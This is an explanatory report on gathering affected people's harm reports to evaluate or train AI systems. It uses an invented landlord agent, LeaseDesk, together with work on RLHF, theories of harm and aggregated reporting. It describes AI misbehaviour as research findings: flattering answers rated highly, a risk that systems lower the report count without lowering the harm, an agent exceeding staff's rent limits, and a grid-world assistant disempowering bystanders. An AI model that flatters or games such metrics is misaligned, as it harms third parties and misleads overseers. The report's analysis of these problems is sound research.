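# Using affected people's own reports of harm as an alignment signal

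## What a harm report is and how it can steer an AI system

A harm report is a statement by a person, or by someone on their behalf, that an AI system made them worse off. AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to. Much of the work on it relies on human feedback, in which people judge a system's outputs and developers use those judgements to measure or change the system. Most of this feedback comes from the system's users and from workers whom developers pay to rate answers, but harm reports can come from a much wider group.

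An affected party is anyone whose life the system changes, whether or not they use it. The user is the person or organisation that instructs the system and for whom it works, and a third party is any affected party who is not the user. This report examines the idea that developers, or outsiders such as regulators, could gather harm reports from all affected parties and use them to judge or train a system. Complaints already have some effect. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, about a week after users began complaining online. Unlike those users, who could see the model's answers, third parties often see only the consequences.

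### A landlord's AI agent

As an invented example, Northgate Homes is a landlord with 1,000 flats. It runs LeaseDesk, an AI agent, meaning a language model that can also send messages, look up records and place orders. Twelve Northgate employees instruct it. Each year about 200 flats fall vacant and 2,000 people apply for them. LeaseDesk rejects 1,500 of the applicants and passes 500 on to the staff. It negotiates new rents with the 800 households that stay. It also answers some 3,000 complaints and repair requests, and ranks them for the contractors.

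Amira applied for a flat, and LeaseDesk rejected her because it had matched her to another woman's eviction record. Suppose 60 of the 1,500 rejections rest on errors of this kind. After three weeks of messages with LeaseDesk, Tomas renewed his lease at 90 dollars a month more than the staff had told LeaseDesk they would accept. Irene, who lives with her four-year-old grandson, has had damp in the bedroom for six winters and no longer writes in about it. Joel owns the house next door, where water from a Northgate pipe runs into the cellar. LeaseDesk ranked the repair as low priority. LeaseDesk works for Northgate, so all four people are third parties, even Tomas, who exchanged dozens of messages with it.

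The parts of this case already exist. Landlords use chatbots to manage their dealings with tenants, according to *Chatbots are becoming a new reality for renters* (Bisaha, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster NPR about a renter who just wanted help from a human. *Proptech Unicorn EliseAI Launches AI Agent Apollo* (Russo, 2026) describes an agent meant for every task in running a property, from answering leasing inquiries to assigning and completing work orders. Automation has gone furthest in tenant screening. *Screened Out of Housing* (TechEquity, 2024) surveyed more than 1,000 renters and 400 landlords in California, and almost two-thirds of the landlords had received screening reports with an AI-generated score or recommendation.

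### How a harm report differs from other feedback

The most common form of feedback on language models is the preference rating, in which a person compares two answers and picks the better one. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) lists what such a comparison leaves out: the rater's reason, the strength of the preference, whether the rater was judging by personal taste or the public good, and anything the rater cared about that neither answer raised. For example, a Northgate manager might pick the firmer of two draft messages to Tomas, and the rating would not record what harm that message did to him.

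A harm report names someone who lost something, and it implies a comparison between how that person is doing and how they would have done otherwise. It doesn't have to be about text the reporter has read. Amira never saw what LeaseDesk wrote about her application, but she can report that she has no flat.

Bug reports measure a product against what its maker intended, so they can miss harm from a product that works as intended. Nothing malfunctioned, for example, when Tomas's rent went up. Companies also tend to handle bugs one at a time. Bug bounties, which pay outsiders for finding faults, are typically meant to resolve each report, as Dai and colleagues observe, and are seldom used to find patterns across them.

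Incident databases also gather many cases, but the best known take in submitted incidents or scrape headlines, and their entries are mostly news events involving any AI system. One entry that Dai and colleagues cite records that the New Orleans police used banned facial-recognition software. It concerns the department's decision to use the tool and contains little about how the tool behaves. Counting such entries gives rough frequencies of newsworthy events. Sixty mistaken rejections at one landlord would probably never make the news, and they would become visible only if someone collected reports about LeaseDesk in particular. This is the idea behind aggregated individual reporting (AIR), which collects individual reports about one AI system, combines them over time and ties the result to action.

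### How feedback becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard method for training a model on human judgements, trains the model to produce what people rate highly. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, using examples of good answers. They then collect comparisons between answers and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which rates how good any piece of text is with a single number. Finally, the first model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

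The second step usually relies on a simple formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. Then the predicted probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores two points more than B, the formula predicts that a rater will choose A about 88% of the time. Training adjusts the scores until the predictions fit the raters' actual choices. The formula accounts only for the rater's choices, so a harm to somebody else affects the reward only if the rater notices it and minds.

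Developers now combine RLHF with other methods, including reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale say that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF, but that companies disclose little about the process.

Harm reports could serve as a training target or an evaluation target. A training target is a quantity that developers train a system to raise or lower. An evaluation target is a quantity that people use to judge a system without training the system to improve it. If Northgate counts harm reports per 1,000 decisions and publishes the figure, the count is an evaluation target. If LeaseDesk's developer subtracts a penalty from the system's reward for each report, the count becomes a training target. Training then rewards anything that lowers the count, including behaviour that leaves the harm in place. The distinction can blur, because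 a developer who tries fifty versions of LeaseDesk and keeps the one with the fewest reports is also optimising against the reports, though more slowly.

An experiment by Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, shows what can happen when somebody's loss is an evaluation target only. They built small grid worlds that held a simulated user, a simulated bystander and an assistant able to move boxes around. They trained the assistant to increase the user's "empowerment", the mutual information between a person's actions and the state of the world some steps later; roughly, how much difference the person's choices make to what happens next. They also measured the bystander's empowerment but kept it out of the training. Their measure of the bystander's loss is

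D = J(bystander, reference assistant) − J(bystander, trained assistant)

where J is empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps discounted, and the reference assistant might simply act at random. A positive D means that the trained assistant left the bystander with less influence. Depending on the conditions, this happened in 27% to 96% of the generated environments, though nothing in the assistant's objective rewarded hurting the bystander. Training on J(user) + λ·J(bystander) instead would turn the bystander's loss into a training target, with λ setting its weight.

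Those percentages should not be applied to real buildings. The simulated bystanders follow fixed rules and cannot push back, and the share of affected environments changed sharply with the assistant's objective even when the layout stayed the same. A larger difference is that researchers can compute D in a grid world, but nobody can compute it for Joel, whose own statement about his cellar is among the few sources of evidence available.

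### Direct and social alignment

Whether Joel's cellar counts as an alignment problem depends on whose goals the system should serve. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) distinguishes direct alignment from social alignment. A system is directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, the entity that creates, runs and controls it, whatever this does to other people. It is socially aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects.

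Their examples show that examining a system may tell us little about which kind of failure has occurred. Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network, and it increases political polarization. The same model and the same harm could come from either kind of failure. If the polarization dismays Mark, he gave the model too narrow a goal, and direct alignment has failed. If he finds out and carries on, the model is doing what its operator wants, and the failure is social.

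The two kinds of alignment differ because of externalities, which are effects on people who did not agree to them and receive no compensation. Korinek and Balwit include unfair discrimination against job and loan applicants among their examples. Joel's cellar is a clear case. Amira's rejection is a mixed case. Northgate also loses when it mistakenly turns away a reliable tenant, so better direct alignment would help her. Tomas's case is hard because LeaseDesk did exactly what Northgate wanted, and Northgate gained from his loss.

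An AI system can be socially aligned even if some people lose. Ideally, society would rank every outcome by a social welfare function, a rule that turns the welfare of all its members into one score, for instance by adding it up or by looking only at the worst-off person. Korinek and Balwit think this ideal is unattainable because people disagree, so they ask only that systems respect the rankings on which society broadly agrees. They also point out that societies allow some harms on purpose, such as when one firm takes business from another in fair competition. Northgate has 200 vacancies and 2,000 applicants, so 1,800 people will go without a flat under any screening system. Their disappointment alone is not evidence against LeaseDesk.

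Nobody can weigh externalities they don't know about. Operators may be unaware of the harm they cause, and Korinek and Balwit add that operators may lack sufficient incentive to find out. They propose an impact assessment modelled on the environmental studies done before a new highway or airport is built. Once a system is running, harm reports from the people affected could supply the same kind of knowledge, though they would not always identify the cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) traces a harmful order by a purchasing agent to several joint causes: the content of a vendor's web page, the search step that fed this page to the model, the model's acceptance of it, the agent's permission to buy things, and a review schedule that could let the same order go out again. Joel can describe the water, but he cannot tell whether the model, its instructions or a contractor's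 backlog put it there.

### Who gets to give feedback

Ordinary RLHF leans towards direct alignment, mainly because of who supplies the data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early RLHF model. About 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, provided the judgements, and they agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The prompts came from OpenAI's customers, most of whom had joined through a waitlist that began with OpenAI employees. The contractors could not see how an answer would be used. OpenAI acknowledged that its customers did not represent everyone whom language models affect. It also said that perhaps the models' greatest limitation was that they usually followed a user's instruction even when this could cause harm in the real world.

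Models have changed a great deal since then, but they are still designed around a single user. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants that affect people other than the user. They note that standard chat formats have one slot for human input, the user's, and that training on preferences commonly combines feedback into a single objective. According to *Position* (2026), which calls for models optimised for well-being, commercial training aims to satisfy each user and rarely makes collective outcomes a primary objective.

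User ratings can favour answers that are bad for someone else. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people on advice about personal conflicts. Participants got either a flattering answer that endorsed what the person had done or one that did not. The flattering answers made people less willing to repair the conflict, by 28% when it was hypothetical and by 10% when participants discussed one from their own lives, yet participants rated those answers about 9% higher in quality. The experiments measured intentions, so they do not show that the other person in the conflict ended up worse off. But that person did not rate the answers, and a reward model trained on these ratings would learn to flatter.

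Developers already give third parties some consideration. Raters for InstructGPT were told to consider harmlessness as well as helpfulness. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its Claude models to behave, distinguishes people whose instructions count from people whose interests count. It says Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other side in a negotiation without representing them. A rule like this might well have helped Tomas, but it rests on the developer's idea of what he would object to, and he has no way to correct that idea.

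At Northgate, the means of giving feedback look like this:

| Affected party | Scale in a year | What LeaseDesk influences | Means of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate's staff | 12 people | Their workload and decisions | Thumbs up or down on every action |
| Applicants (Amira) | 2,000, of whom it rejects 1,500 | Whether a human sees the application | None; the rejection email accepts no replies |
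| Tenants renewing a lease (Tomas) | 800 households | The rent | None |
| Tenants with a complaint (Irene, formerly) | 3,000 messages | Whether and when a contractor comes | "Was this helpful?" at the end of the chat |
| Other residents and neighbours (Irene's grandson, Joel) | Nobody counts them | Damp, leaks, noise | None |

Only the staff and the tenants who complain see a feedback button. Tenants use theirs to rate the chat, so a polite answer can get a good rating while the bedroom stays damp. Irene stopped seeing the button when she stopped writing.

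Adding a button for applicants would help less than it seems. When TechEquity asked renters which company had screened them, 3% named a screening company and 76% named their landlord or property manager. The housing publication Shelterforce (2025) reported that many screening tools return only a score or a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, without a reason. According to the news outlet The Markup, applicants in the United States learn of errors only after a rejection. The landlord must then name the company behind a negative report, but federal law doesn't require the landlord to share the report itself. Amira could easily conclude that somebody else had applied first.

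Even if a form reached everyone, people may exaggerate to get a repair sooner, stop complaining about conditions they have grown used to, or never find out that a system harmed them. Future people and animals cannot file reports at all. Those who do report will also want incompatible things, since giving a flat to Amira means another applicant does not get it.

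## What a report of harm is evidence of

Philosophers disagree about what counts as a loss and what to compare it with, and these disagreements affect how much a harm report can prove.

### Four accounts of harm

The most common account of harm concerns the comparison. On the counterfactual comparative account, as Johansson and Risberg, in *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, define it, an event harms someone if that person would have been better off had the event not occurred. If W stands for how well the person's life goes, the size of the harm is

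H = W(without the event) − W(with the event)

The first term can be hard to fill in, as Amira's case shows. LeaseDesk passes 500 applicants on to the staff, who have 200 flats to give. If it had also passed on the 60 people it rejected by mistake, and the staff had treated them like everyone else, about 21 of them would have got a flat. Nobody can say whether Amira is one of the 21, and there may be no fact to discover. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) summarises a paper in which the philosopher Adam Wingårdh argues that for most ordinary harms, it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off otherwise. One possible answer is that the mistake deprived Amira of a 36% chance of a flat, and that losing a chance is already a loss.

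A better-known difficulty is pre-emption, in which a harmful event takes the place of a worse one. In Johansson and Risberg's example, the Joker sprays tear gas into one of Batman's eyes. He could have left Batman alone, but if he hadn't sprayed one eye, he would have sprayed both. Batman would have been worse off without the one-eye spraying, so on the counterfactual account it did not harm him, which is hard to believe. Now suppose that without LeaseDesk, Northgate would have used an older screening service that makes the same mistake about Amira and also sends the result to other landlords. Northgate could use the same reasoning to answer her report by saying that LeaseDesk did not harm her.

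Several philosophers have tried to repair the account by changing the baseline. Immerman, in *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, compares what happened with, roughly, what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg, in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, reply that this fails when an agent does several things at once, as AI agents constantly do. If LeaseDesk raises a tenant's rent and at the same moment sends her a notice about bin collection, she would have been better off had it done nothing, so Immerman's account seems to count the notice as a harm too. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* instead limits the comparison to alternatives that are relevant to the question at hand. For Amira, an obvious alternative is that LeaseDesk checks the date of birth on the eviction record before rejecting her. This seems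 the most useful repair for judging AI systems, but somebody has to choose the relevant alternative, because her report cannot determine which one it is.

Johansson and Risberg would drop the formula. They hold that to harm someone is to affect their well-being adversely, and that neither counterfactuals nor causes fully capture this idea. In one of their cases, an all-knowing being believes that Robin is in pain, and would lack this belief only if Robin were not in pain. The counterfactual account then implies, absurdly, that the belief harms Robin. Joel's report is similar. If he had not filed it, that would have been because his cellar was dry. The report is evidence of a harm but is not itself a harm, so a developer who eliminates reports has not necessarily helped anybody.

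The other three accounts concern what the person loses, and they correspond to the main theories in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. If harm is a worse balance of pleasure and pain, nobody is better placed to judge it than the person who feels it. But Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, imagines someone who breaks your arm while you are unconscious and then restores it. You feel nothing, yet the break seems to have harmed you. Rabenberg uses the case against the view that harm is a clash with the victim's will, but it also casts doubt on the pleasure theory. So does Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people a lifetime of pleasant illusions. Defenders of the pleasure theory answer that we distrust the machine because caring about real achievements usually brings us more pleasure.

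On a desire theory, people are harmed when they don't get what they want. Their reports are then good evidence of harm as long as they know their options. The encyclopedia describes a monk, raised in a monastery, who could leave to become a cook or a gardener but stays because he has no idea what either life would be like. He gets what he wants, yet staying may still be worse for him. Irene's silence about the damp is a related problem, since people can adapt their wants to bad conditions. Some philosophers therefore look to what a person would want if fully informed, which makes a report of what she wants now only indirect evidence.

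Now suppose Joel grows mushrooms in his cellar and is delighted that water is leaking in. According to objective-list theories, certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. If health is on the list, an inspector who finds dangerous mould could conclude that the leak harms Joel, even though Joel would never report any harm. Critics find such theories elitist. A hybrid version counts the listed goods only when the person also enjoys or wants them.

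These theories of well-being agree about most ordinary cases, including Amira's. She is unhappy, she did not get the flat she wanted, and she has no home. Northgate therefore doesn't need to choose between the theories to read her report, but it does need to choose a baseline to work out what LeaseDesk did to her.

### Harm, offence and disappointment

People can sincerely complain about things that are not harms. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that society may restrict a person's freedom only to prevent harm to others, so the limits of freedom depend on what counts as harm. A definition has to be narrow enough to protect freedom without leaving out real harms, which McLeod, Shaw and Tanyi call the scope problem in *Needs, harms, and liberalism*.

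Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, distinguished harm from offence in *Harm to Others* (1984) and *Offense to Others* (1985). Harm, in the legally relevant sense, is a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Offence is an unpleasant state of mind, such as disgust or embarrassment, that someone else wrongfully causes. Feinberg considered offence generally less serious than harm, and thought the law should weigh how intense and avoidable it is against the value of the conduct that causes it. An applicant who finds LeaseDesk's cheerful rejection email insulting has a complaint about offence. Rewriting the email would resolve that complaint but wouldn't help Amira.

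A report of harm may also reflect only disappointment. Mill observed that whoever wins a competitive examination gains from other people's disappointment, and that society rightly allows this. In an example from Johansson and Risberg, nobody loses anything. Batman gives Robin a very good set of golf clubs, when he would otherwise have given him an excellent set. The counterfactual account implies that the gift harmed Robin, but it seems plain that Batman did him a favour. A tenant whose repair takes two days when it could have taken one is in the same position as Robin.

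Where people draw these lines also changes over time. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes how concepts related to harm have spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour and vertically to milder ones. Psychologists in the 1970s used "bullying" for repeated, intentional aggression by children against weaker children. The word now also covers behaviour between adults at work, shunning a colleague, and acts that are unintentional or not repeated. Haslam and colleagues also review a study of about 800,000 psychology abstracts from 1970 to 2018, in which "bullying", "trauma", "harassment", "addiction" and "prejudice" all became relatively more frequent and some broadened in meaning. *The semantic inflation of "trauma" in psychology* (2023) examined a similar collection and found that authors had come to use "trauma" in less severe contexts.

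The trend has exceptions. Researchers who diagnosed the same people using successive editions of the American manual of mental disorders found that the criteria had not generally loosened, though some diagnoses, such as autism, did expand. This research also concerns particular psychological concepts and does not measure how people use a complaint form.

Differences between individuals matter more for harm reports. In *Development and validation of the Harm Concept Breadth Scale*, McGrath and Haslam (2020) used short descriptions of borderline cases to measure how widely people apply concepts of harm such as bullying, trauma and prejudice, in three studies of 301 to 350 people each. According to Haslam and colleagues, people with a broad concept of bullying tend to have broad concepts of trauma and prejudice too. Breadth is associated with empathy and liberal politics, but not with age. Two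 tenants with the same experience could therefore disagree about whether it was a harm, and a rise in reports over ten years could come from a change in the tenants rather than in what happened to them.

Haslam and colleagues think that widening "abuse" to include neglectful parenting helped people recognise it as a problem, but that broad concepts may also make severe harms seem trivial. Kitsik (2025), in *Conceptual inflation, communication and understanding, and collective attention*, doubts that wider concepts confuse people much, since speakers can always add detail, as in "harassment on the street" or "slightly racist". Kitsik thinks the dispute is better understood as one about which problems get a community's limited time and money. If this is right, a complaint form should ask people what happened and how it affected them. Northgate can then decide whose repair comes first without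 settling which complaints count as "harm".

### The argument for listening

Suppose that Northgate has agreed on a baseline and on what counts as harm. It still needs a reason to collect reports when it already has LeaseDesk's complete logs. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Affected people have evidence about the system's effects that nobody else has.
2. Their reports pass this evidence on.
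3. No better measure of those effects is available.

The first premise is plausible because people know their own circumstances. Dai and colleagues review work on "everyday algorithm auditing", in which ordinary users draw on their cultural background and knowledge of a particular job to find faults, including ones nobody had looked for. Similarly, the log may record Joel's leak as "low priority", but Joel knows the water has reached the boiler.

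People may know they are worse off without knowing why. In the formula for H, a reporter has direct evidence of W with the event but usually has to guess at W without it. This seriously limits what one report can establish, but it does not refute the premise. Northgate cannot look up the depth of the water, but it can find the cause of Joel's delay in its records once it knows to look.

A newer objection is that a language model could detect the problems in the logs by itself. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested something close to this in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They started with a strong model's answers to 500 difficult questions, mostly about software, mathematics and logic. A second model damaged each answer in four ways, for example by deleting the condition from a database command so that it would erase every account instead of only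 the inactive ones. It also wrote the kind of short remark a user might send in reply. Then either the second model (the large one in the table below) or a smaller one tried to improve the damaged answer, with or without the remark in its prompt, and a judge model checked whether the fault had been fixed.

| Test | Model revising the answer | Success without feedback | Success with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
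| Damaged answers, simulated feedback | Large | 86% | 96% |
| Damaged answers, simulated feedback | Small | 49% | 81% |
| Real conversations, real feedback | Large | 70% | 89% |
| Real conversations, real feedback | Small | 26% | 53% |

For the small model on damaged answers, the paper also gives 43% and 78%. Even being told only that the answer was wrong helped the large model by about 3 percentage points and the small one by about 10. This is encouraging because harm reports often say little more than that.

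Don-Yehiya and colleagues also looked at the cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the problem. When the judge model directly compared the two revisions of a real answer, it chose the fixed one 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. It tended to choose the revision with better style. The researchers suggest that the feedback contains information the models lack.

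The title claims too much, since the large model repaired 86% of the damaged answers with no feedback. The simulated remarks came from the model that had planted the faults, so they were unusually well informed. In the real conversations, the only test of success was whether the new answer addressed the user's remark. A model that never saw the remark could hardly aim for that, and human annotators agreed only weakly with the judge about which answers succeeded. Before this test, a model had also excluded about half of the real remarks, such as a request to make a recipe vegan, as irrelevant to other users. All of the feedback concerned bad answers, and the study did not measure harm. Still, it gives some support to the first premise, and the case for third parties should be stronger, because a model rereading a conversation can see the faulty answer, while the state of Joel's cellar may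 not appear in the logs.

The second premise runs into trouble with severity. Suppose a form asks for a rating from 0 to 10, and each person turns the true severity S into a rating R by a personal rule:

R = a + b·S

If Tomas has a = 2 and b = 1, he rates a harm of 6 as an 8. If Irene has a = 0 and b = 0.5, she rates a harm of 8 as a 4. Northgate would then attend to Tomas first, although Irene is worse off.

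Daniel Benjamin and colleagues measured such differences in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023). They asked about 3,350 online workers calibration questions that everyone should answer the same way, such as how they would rate the life of the same imaginary person. Respondents used the scales in substantially different ways, and these differences correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for the differences changed some conclusions about who was better off. A complaint form could include a few such questions, though few people reporting a serious harm would want to answer them.

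Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang make a deeper criticism in *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019). Answers such as "slight", "moderate" and "severe" have an order, but nothing fixes the distances between them. Everyone in one building might report moderate harm, while in another building half report slight harm and half severe. If the answers are scored 1, 2 and 3, both buildings average 2. If they are scored 1, 2 and 10, the second building is worse, with an average of 5.5 against 2. If they are scored 1, 5 and 6, the first is worse, with an average of 5 against 3.5. Bond and Lang re-examined nine well-known areas of happiness research and found they could reverse the standard results with plausible changes to the scoring.

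The best response is to use the scale only for concrete losses, such as days without heating, dollars of extra rent or centimetres of water, which mean the same whoever reports them. These measures don't show how much each loss matters to the person, which remains hard to compare between people, but they give Northgate evidence it can check and act on.

As it stands, the third premise is false. An auditor could send LeaseDesk 1,000 test applications with known histories and count the false matches. This would measure the error rate far better than waiting for complaints, since the people affected may not know about the error. Behaviour is another alternative to reports as evidence. Economists turned to people's choices as evidence of well-being partly because feelings are hard to measure, and Northgate can easily count the tenants who leave. But choices can be misleading. Tomas renewed his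 lease, which looks like satisfaction but may only show that moving would have cost him more than 90 dollars a month.

Audits have the opposite weakness, because they work best for failures the auditor has already imagined. Dai and colleagues therefore present individual reporting as a complement to other evaluations. The argument needs only a weaker third premise, that no other measure makes reports redundant, which is hard to deny. Reports are most valuable for discovering problems, and once a problem is known, an audit will often measure it better.

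### The right to a say

Some people think that Northgate should listen to Joel even if it learns nothing from him. Dai and colleagues base their proposal partly on the belief that people who interact with AI systems should be able to express their views about those systems. The philosopher Matthew Congdon gives one reason to listen. He argues that someone who says "this was wrong" is asking others to recognise the wrong, and that if they respond with silence, they inflict a "second injury" of indifference. *Ethical and epistemological considerations in applying moral injury (MI) concepts* applies this argument to the treatment of refugees.

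This argument calls for a system that answers everyone who reports harm, because the fortieth tenant to report the same broken lift would have as good a claim to an answer as the first. If reports mattered only as evidence, that fortieth report would be nearly worthless, and Northgate could survey 200 tenants a year and ignore the rest. Even if a sensor detected every leak and made Joel's evidence mostly unnecessary, Northgate would still have a duty to reply to him.

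A right to speak regardless of accuracy need not reward false accusations, as a critic might object, because it entitles people to a reply but not to agreement. Northgate can investigate Joel's report, conclude that the water comes from his own pipe, and tell him why. It would fail him if it collected his report only to improve LeaseDesk and never wrote back.

### Three roles for a report

How far Northgate should believe a report depends on how it plans to use the report. The most demanding use is to treat the report as enough to establish that there was harm. This makes sense when the harm is itself an experience. If a tenant sincerely says that LeaseDesk's messages frightened her, there is little left to check about the fear. Kitsik notes, drawing on Haslam, that the victim's perception has become decisive in some definitions of bullying. But even when a report is enough to establish the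 feeling, it does not establish who caused it or whether anyone did wrong.

More often, a report is evidence that raises the probability of harm. Of LeaseDesk's 1,500 rejections, 60, or 4%, are mistakes. Suppose that 30% of the wrongly rejected applicants complain of an error, as do 3% of the others. Northgate then receives 18 correct complaints and about 43 incorrect ones. Most complainants are wrong, but each complaint is still strong evidence because it raises the probability that the rejection was a mistake from 4% to about 30%, more than a sevenfold increase.

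A report can also trigger a review, which requires only a low standard of evidence. If checking a date of birth takes five minutes, Northgate should do it for all 61 complaints, but it would be foolish to reverse all 61 rejections. The American system for reporting vaccine side effects works this way. According to Dai and colleagues, an unusual number of reports of one side effect leads to further research on the vaccine.

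Problems arise when an organisation collects reports for one role and uses them in another. Northgate might reasonably invite tenants to report anything that worries them, because a staff member will look into it. If LeaseDesk's developer then makes the number of reports a training target without anyone reviewing them first, each worry counts as a proven harm in training.

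## Judging a deployed system by the reports it draws

A single complaint gives Northgate a reason to check one rejection. Someone who collects many complaints about the same system, and knows how many people it has dealt with, can learn what kind of mistake the system makes and who suffers most from it.

### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues define an AIR system as involving three parties. The reports are about the evaluated system, here LeaseDesk. The affected population is everyone who may report, which for a chatbot could include users' friends and families. The administrator collects the reports and decides which questions go on the form and how to combine the answers.

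An AIR system collects individual reports, combines them over time and links them to action. Northgate could create that link by deciding, for example, to switch off LeaseDesk's record matching after five confirmed mix-ups of eviction records in one month and keep it off until someone has fixed it.

Most existing schemes lack at least one of these components. Flaw disclosure programmes, through which outsiders tell a developer about a specific fault, collect individual reports but don't combine them or tie the totals to action. Red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, often happens before release and relies on people the developer picked. Anthropic's Clio looks for patterns in real use by sorting conversations with Claude into clusters. But it draws on all conversations rather than those in which somebody noticed a problem, and people like Joel take no part in those conversations.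 Incident databases don't focus on a single system. Dai and colleagues knew of no public AIR system for AI in mainstream use.

The choice of administrator matters a great deal. LeaseDesk's developer knows when it changed the model and can undo the change, but it can also ignore the results or keep them secret. It may do so for legal reasons. McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, observes in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that a company's written record of harms can become evidence against it in court. When a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction in March 2026, about two thousand similar lawsuits were awaiting the outcome. Many companies therefore collect complaints and bug reports without calling them harms.

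Northgate could run the system itself, as a hospital system has done with an AI tool that writes up doctors' appointments. A customer like this can't alter the model, but it can change how its staff use the tool and press the developer to fix problems. This might work well for Amira, but probably not for Tomas, since Northgate gained from his higher rent.

An outside body such as a tenants' union has no such conflict of interest. It would know little beyond what people reported and could not fix anything itself, though it could go to the press or to court. Its main problem is funding. Foundations pay for many outside audits, and Dai and colleagues note that many of the auditors shut down.

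### Why some reports led to action

Dai and colleagues review several schemes that gathered reports from the public, and the results varied widely.

| Scheme | Who collects the reports | How they combine them | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAERS, for vaccine side effects | Two US health agencies | They compare the frequency of each side effect with a baseline | Research on particular side effects, and public notices |
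| Consumer Complaint Database, for banks and lenders | The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau | It mainly forwards each complaint to the company, which must respond | Answers to individuals |
| RegretsReporter, for YouTube recommendations | The Mozilla foundation, through a browser extension | It measured how often YouTube had recommended the videos people regretted watching | Public statements by YouTube, but no confirmed change |
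| FairFare, for ride-hailing pay | Researchers working with labour organisers | They calculate average pay and the extent of underpayment | Drivers organised, and the figures influenced legislation |

The contrast between vaccines and consumer finance is useful because federal agencies run both reporting schemes. The finance bureau can take companies to court, and academics who analysed its complaints together found troubling trends. Yet Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement action or law that came out of the bureau's complaint database, and they blame its focus on answering each complaint separately. The lack of known cases is weak evidence, since an agency need not announce what prompted an investigation, but it fits the general pattern.

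Mozilla's RegretsReporter combined people's reports and found that YouTube's recommendations accounted for a disproportionate share of the videos they regretted, and that people who did not speak English fared worst. But only YouTube could change the recommendations, and it never said whether it had. FairFare's figures were useful to drivers and legislators, who could act without the companies' consent. Reports seem most likely to lead to action when someone turns them into a rate and gives it to a person with the power to respond.

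OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update even though nobody ran a reporting system. Dai and colleagues suggest that likes and reposts served the same purpose by showing that a great many people had noticed the same problem. This depends on the problem being easy to illustrate and entertaining to share. A mistaken eviction record is neither, unlike a flattering chatbot.

### From complaints to relative risk

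Suppose Northgate notices that rejected applicants with very common surnames complain a lot. This could mean that LeaseDesk confuses them with other people more often, or only that they complain more readily. Dai, Gradu and colleagues (2025), in *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, work out the assumptions needed to tell these explanations apart.

Write G for belonging to the group, Y for suffering the harm and R for filing a report. P(Y | G) is then the probability of harm for a member of the group. The argument uses four quantities:

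- The base share, P(G), is the group's share of everyone the system deals with.
- The reporting share, P(G | R), is the group's share of the people who report.
- The report-to-incidence ratio is ρ = P(R) / P(Y), the probability that a person reports divided by the probability that a person suffers the harm. For the group, it is ρ_G = P(R | G) / P(Y | G).
- The relative risk, P(Y | G) / P(Y), is how many times more often the group suffers the harm than people do on average.

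Northgate wants the relative risk but can observe only the two shares. Suppose the reporting share is at least β times the base share, and the group's report-to-incidence ratio is at most b times the average. The proof that the relative risk is at least β/b is short:

1. By the definition of the ratios, P(Y | G) = P(R | G) / ρ_G and P(Y) = P(R) / ρ.
2. Dividing one by the other gives: relative risk = [P(R | G) / P(R)] × [ρ / ρ_G].
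3. By Bayes' rule, P(R | G) / P(R) = P(G | R) / P(G). This is the reporting share divided by the base share, so it is at least β.
4. Since ρ_G is at most b × ρ, the fraction ρ / ρ_G is at least 1/b.
5. The relative risk is therefore at least β × 1/b.

In Dai and colleagues' example, β is 1.75 and b is 1.25, so the relative risk is at least 1.75 / 1.25 = 1.4. At Northgate, people with common surnames might make up 20% of rejected applicants and 35% of those who complain, which gives the same β. If their ratio of reports to harm is at most 25% above average, LeaseDesk wrongly rejects them at least 40% more often than average.

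The conclusion depends on b, which nobody can calculate from the reports. If b is 2, the same complaints guarantee only a relative risk of at least 0.875, so people with common surnames might be faring better than average. The formula can also miss harm to groups that underreport. If elderly tenants suffered twice the average harm but had half the average report-to-incidence ratio, their reporting share would equal their base share, and the comparison would not flag the harm. It also cannot reveal a harm that falls equally on everyone.

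### From complaints to the error rate

Relative risk doesn't show how common the harm is. For this, Northgate needs to know how often people report correctly and incorrectly. Let I be the share of the group that suffers the harm, t the share of those people who report it, and f the share of the others who report anyway. Then

P(R | G) = t·I + f·(1 − I)

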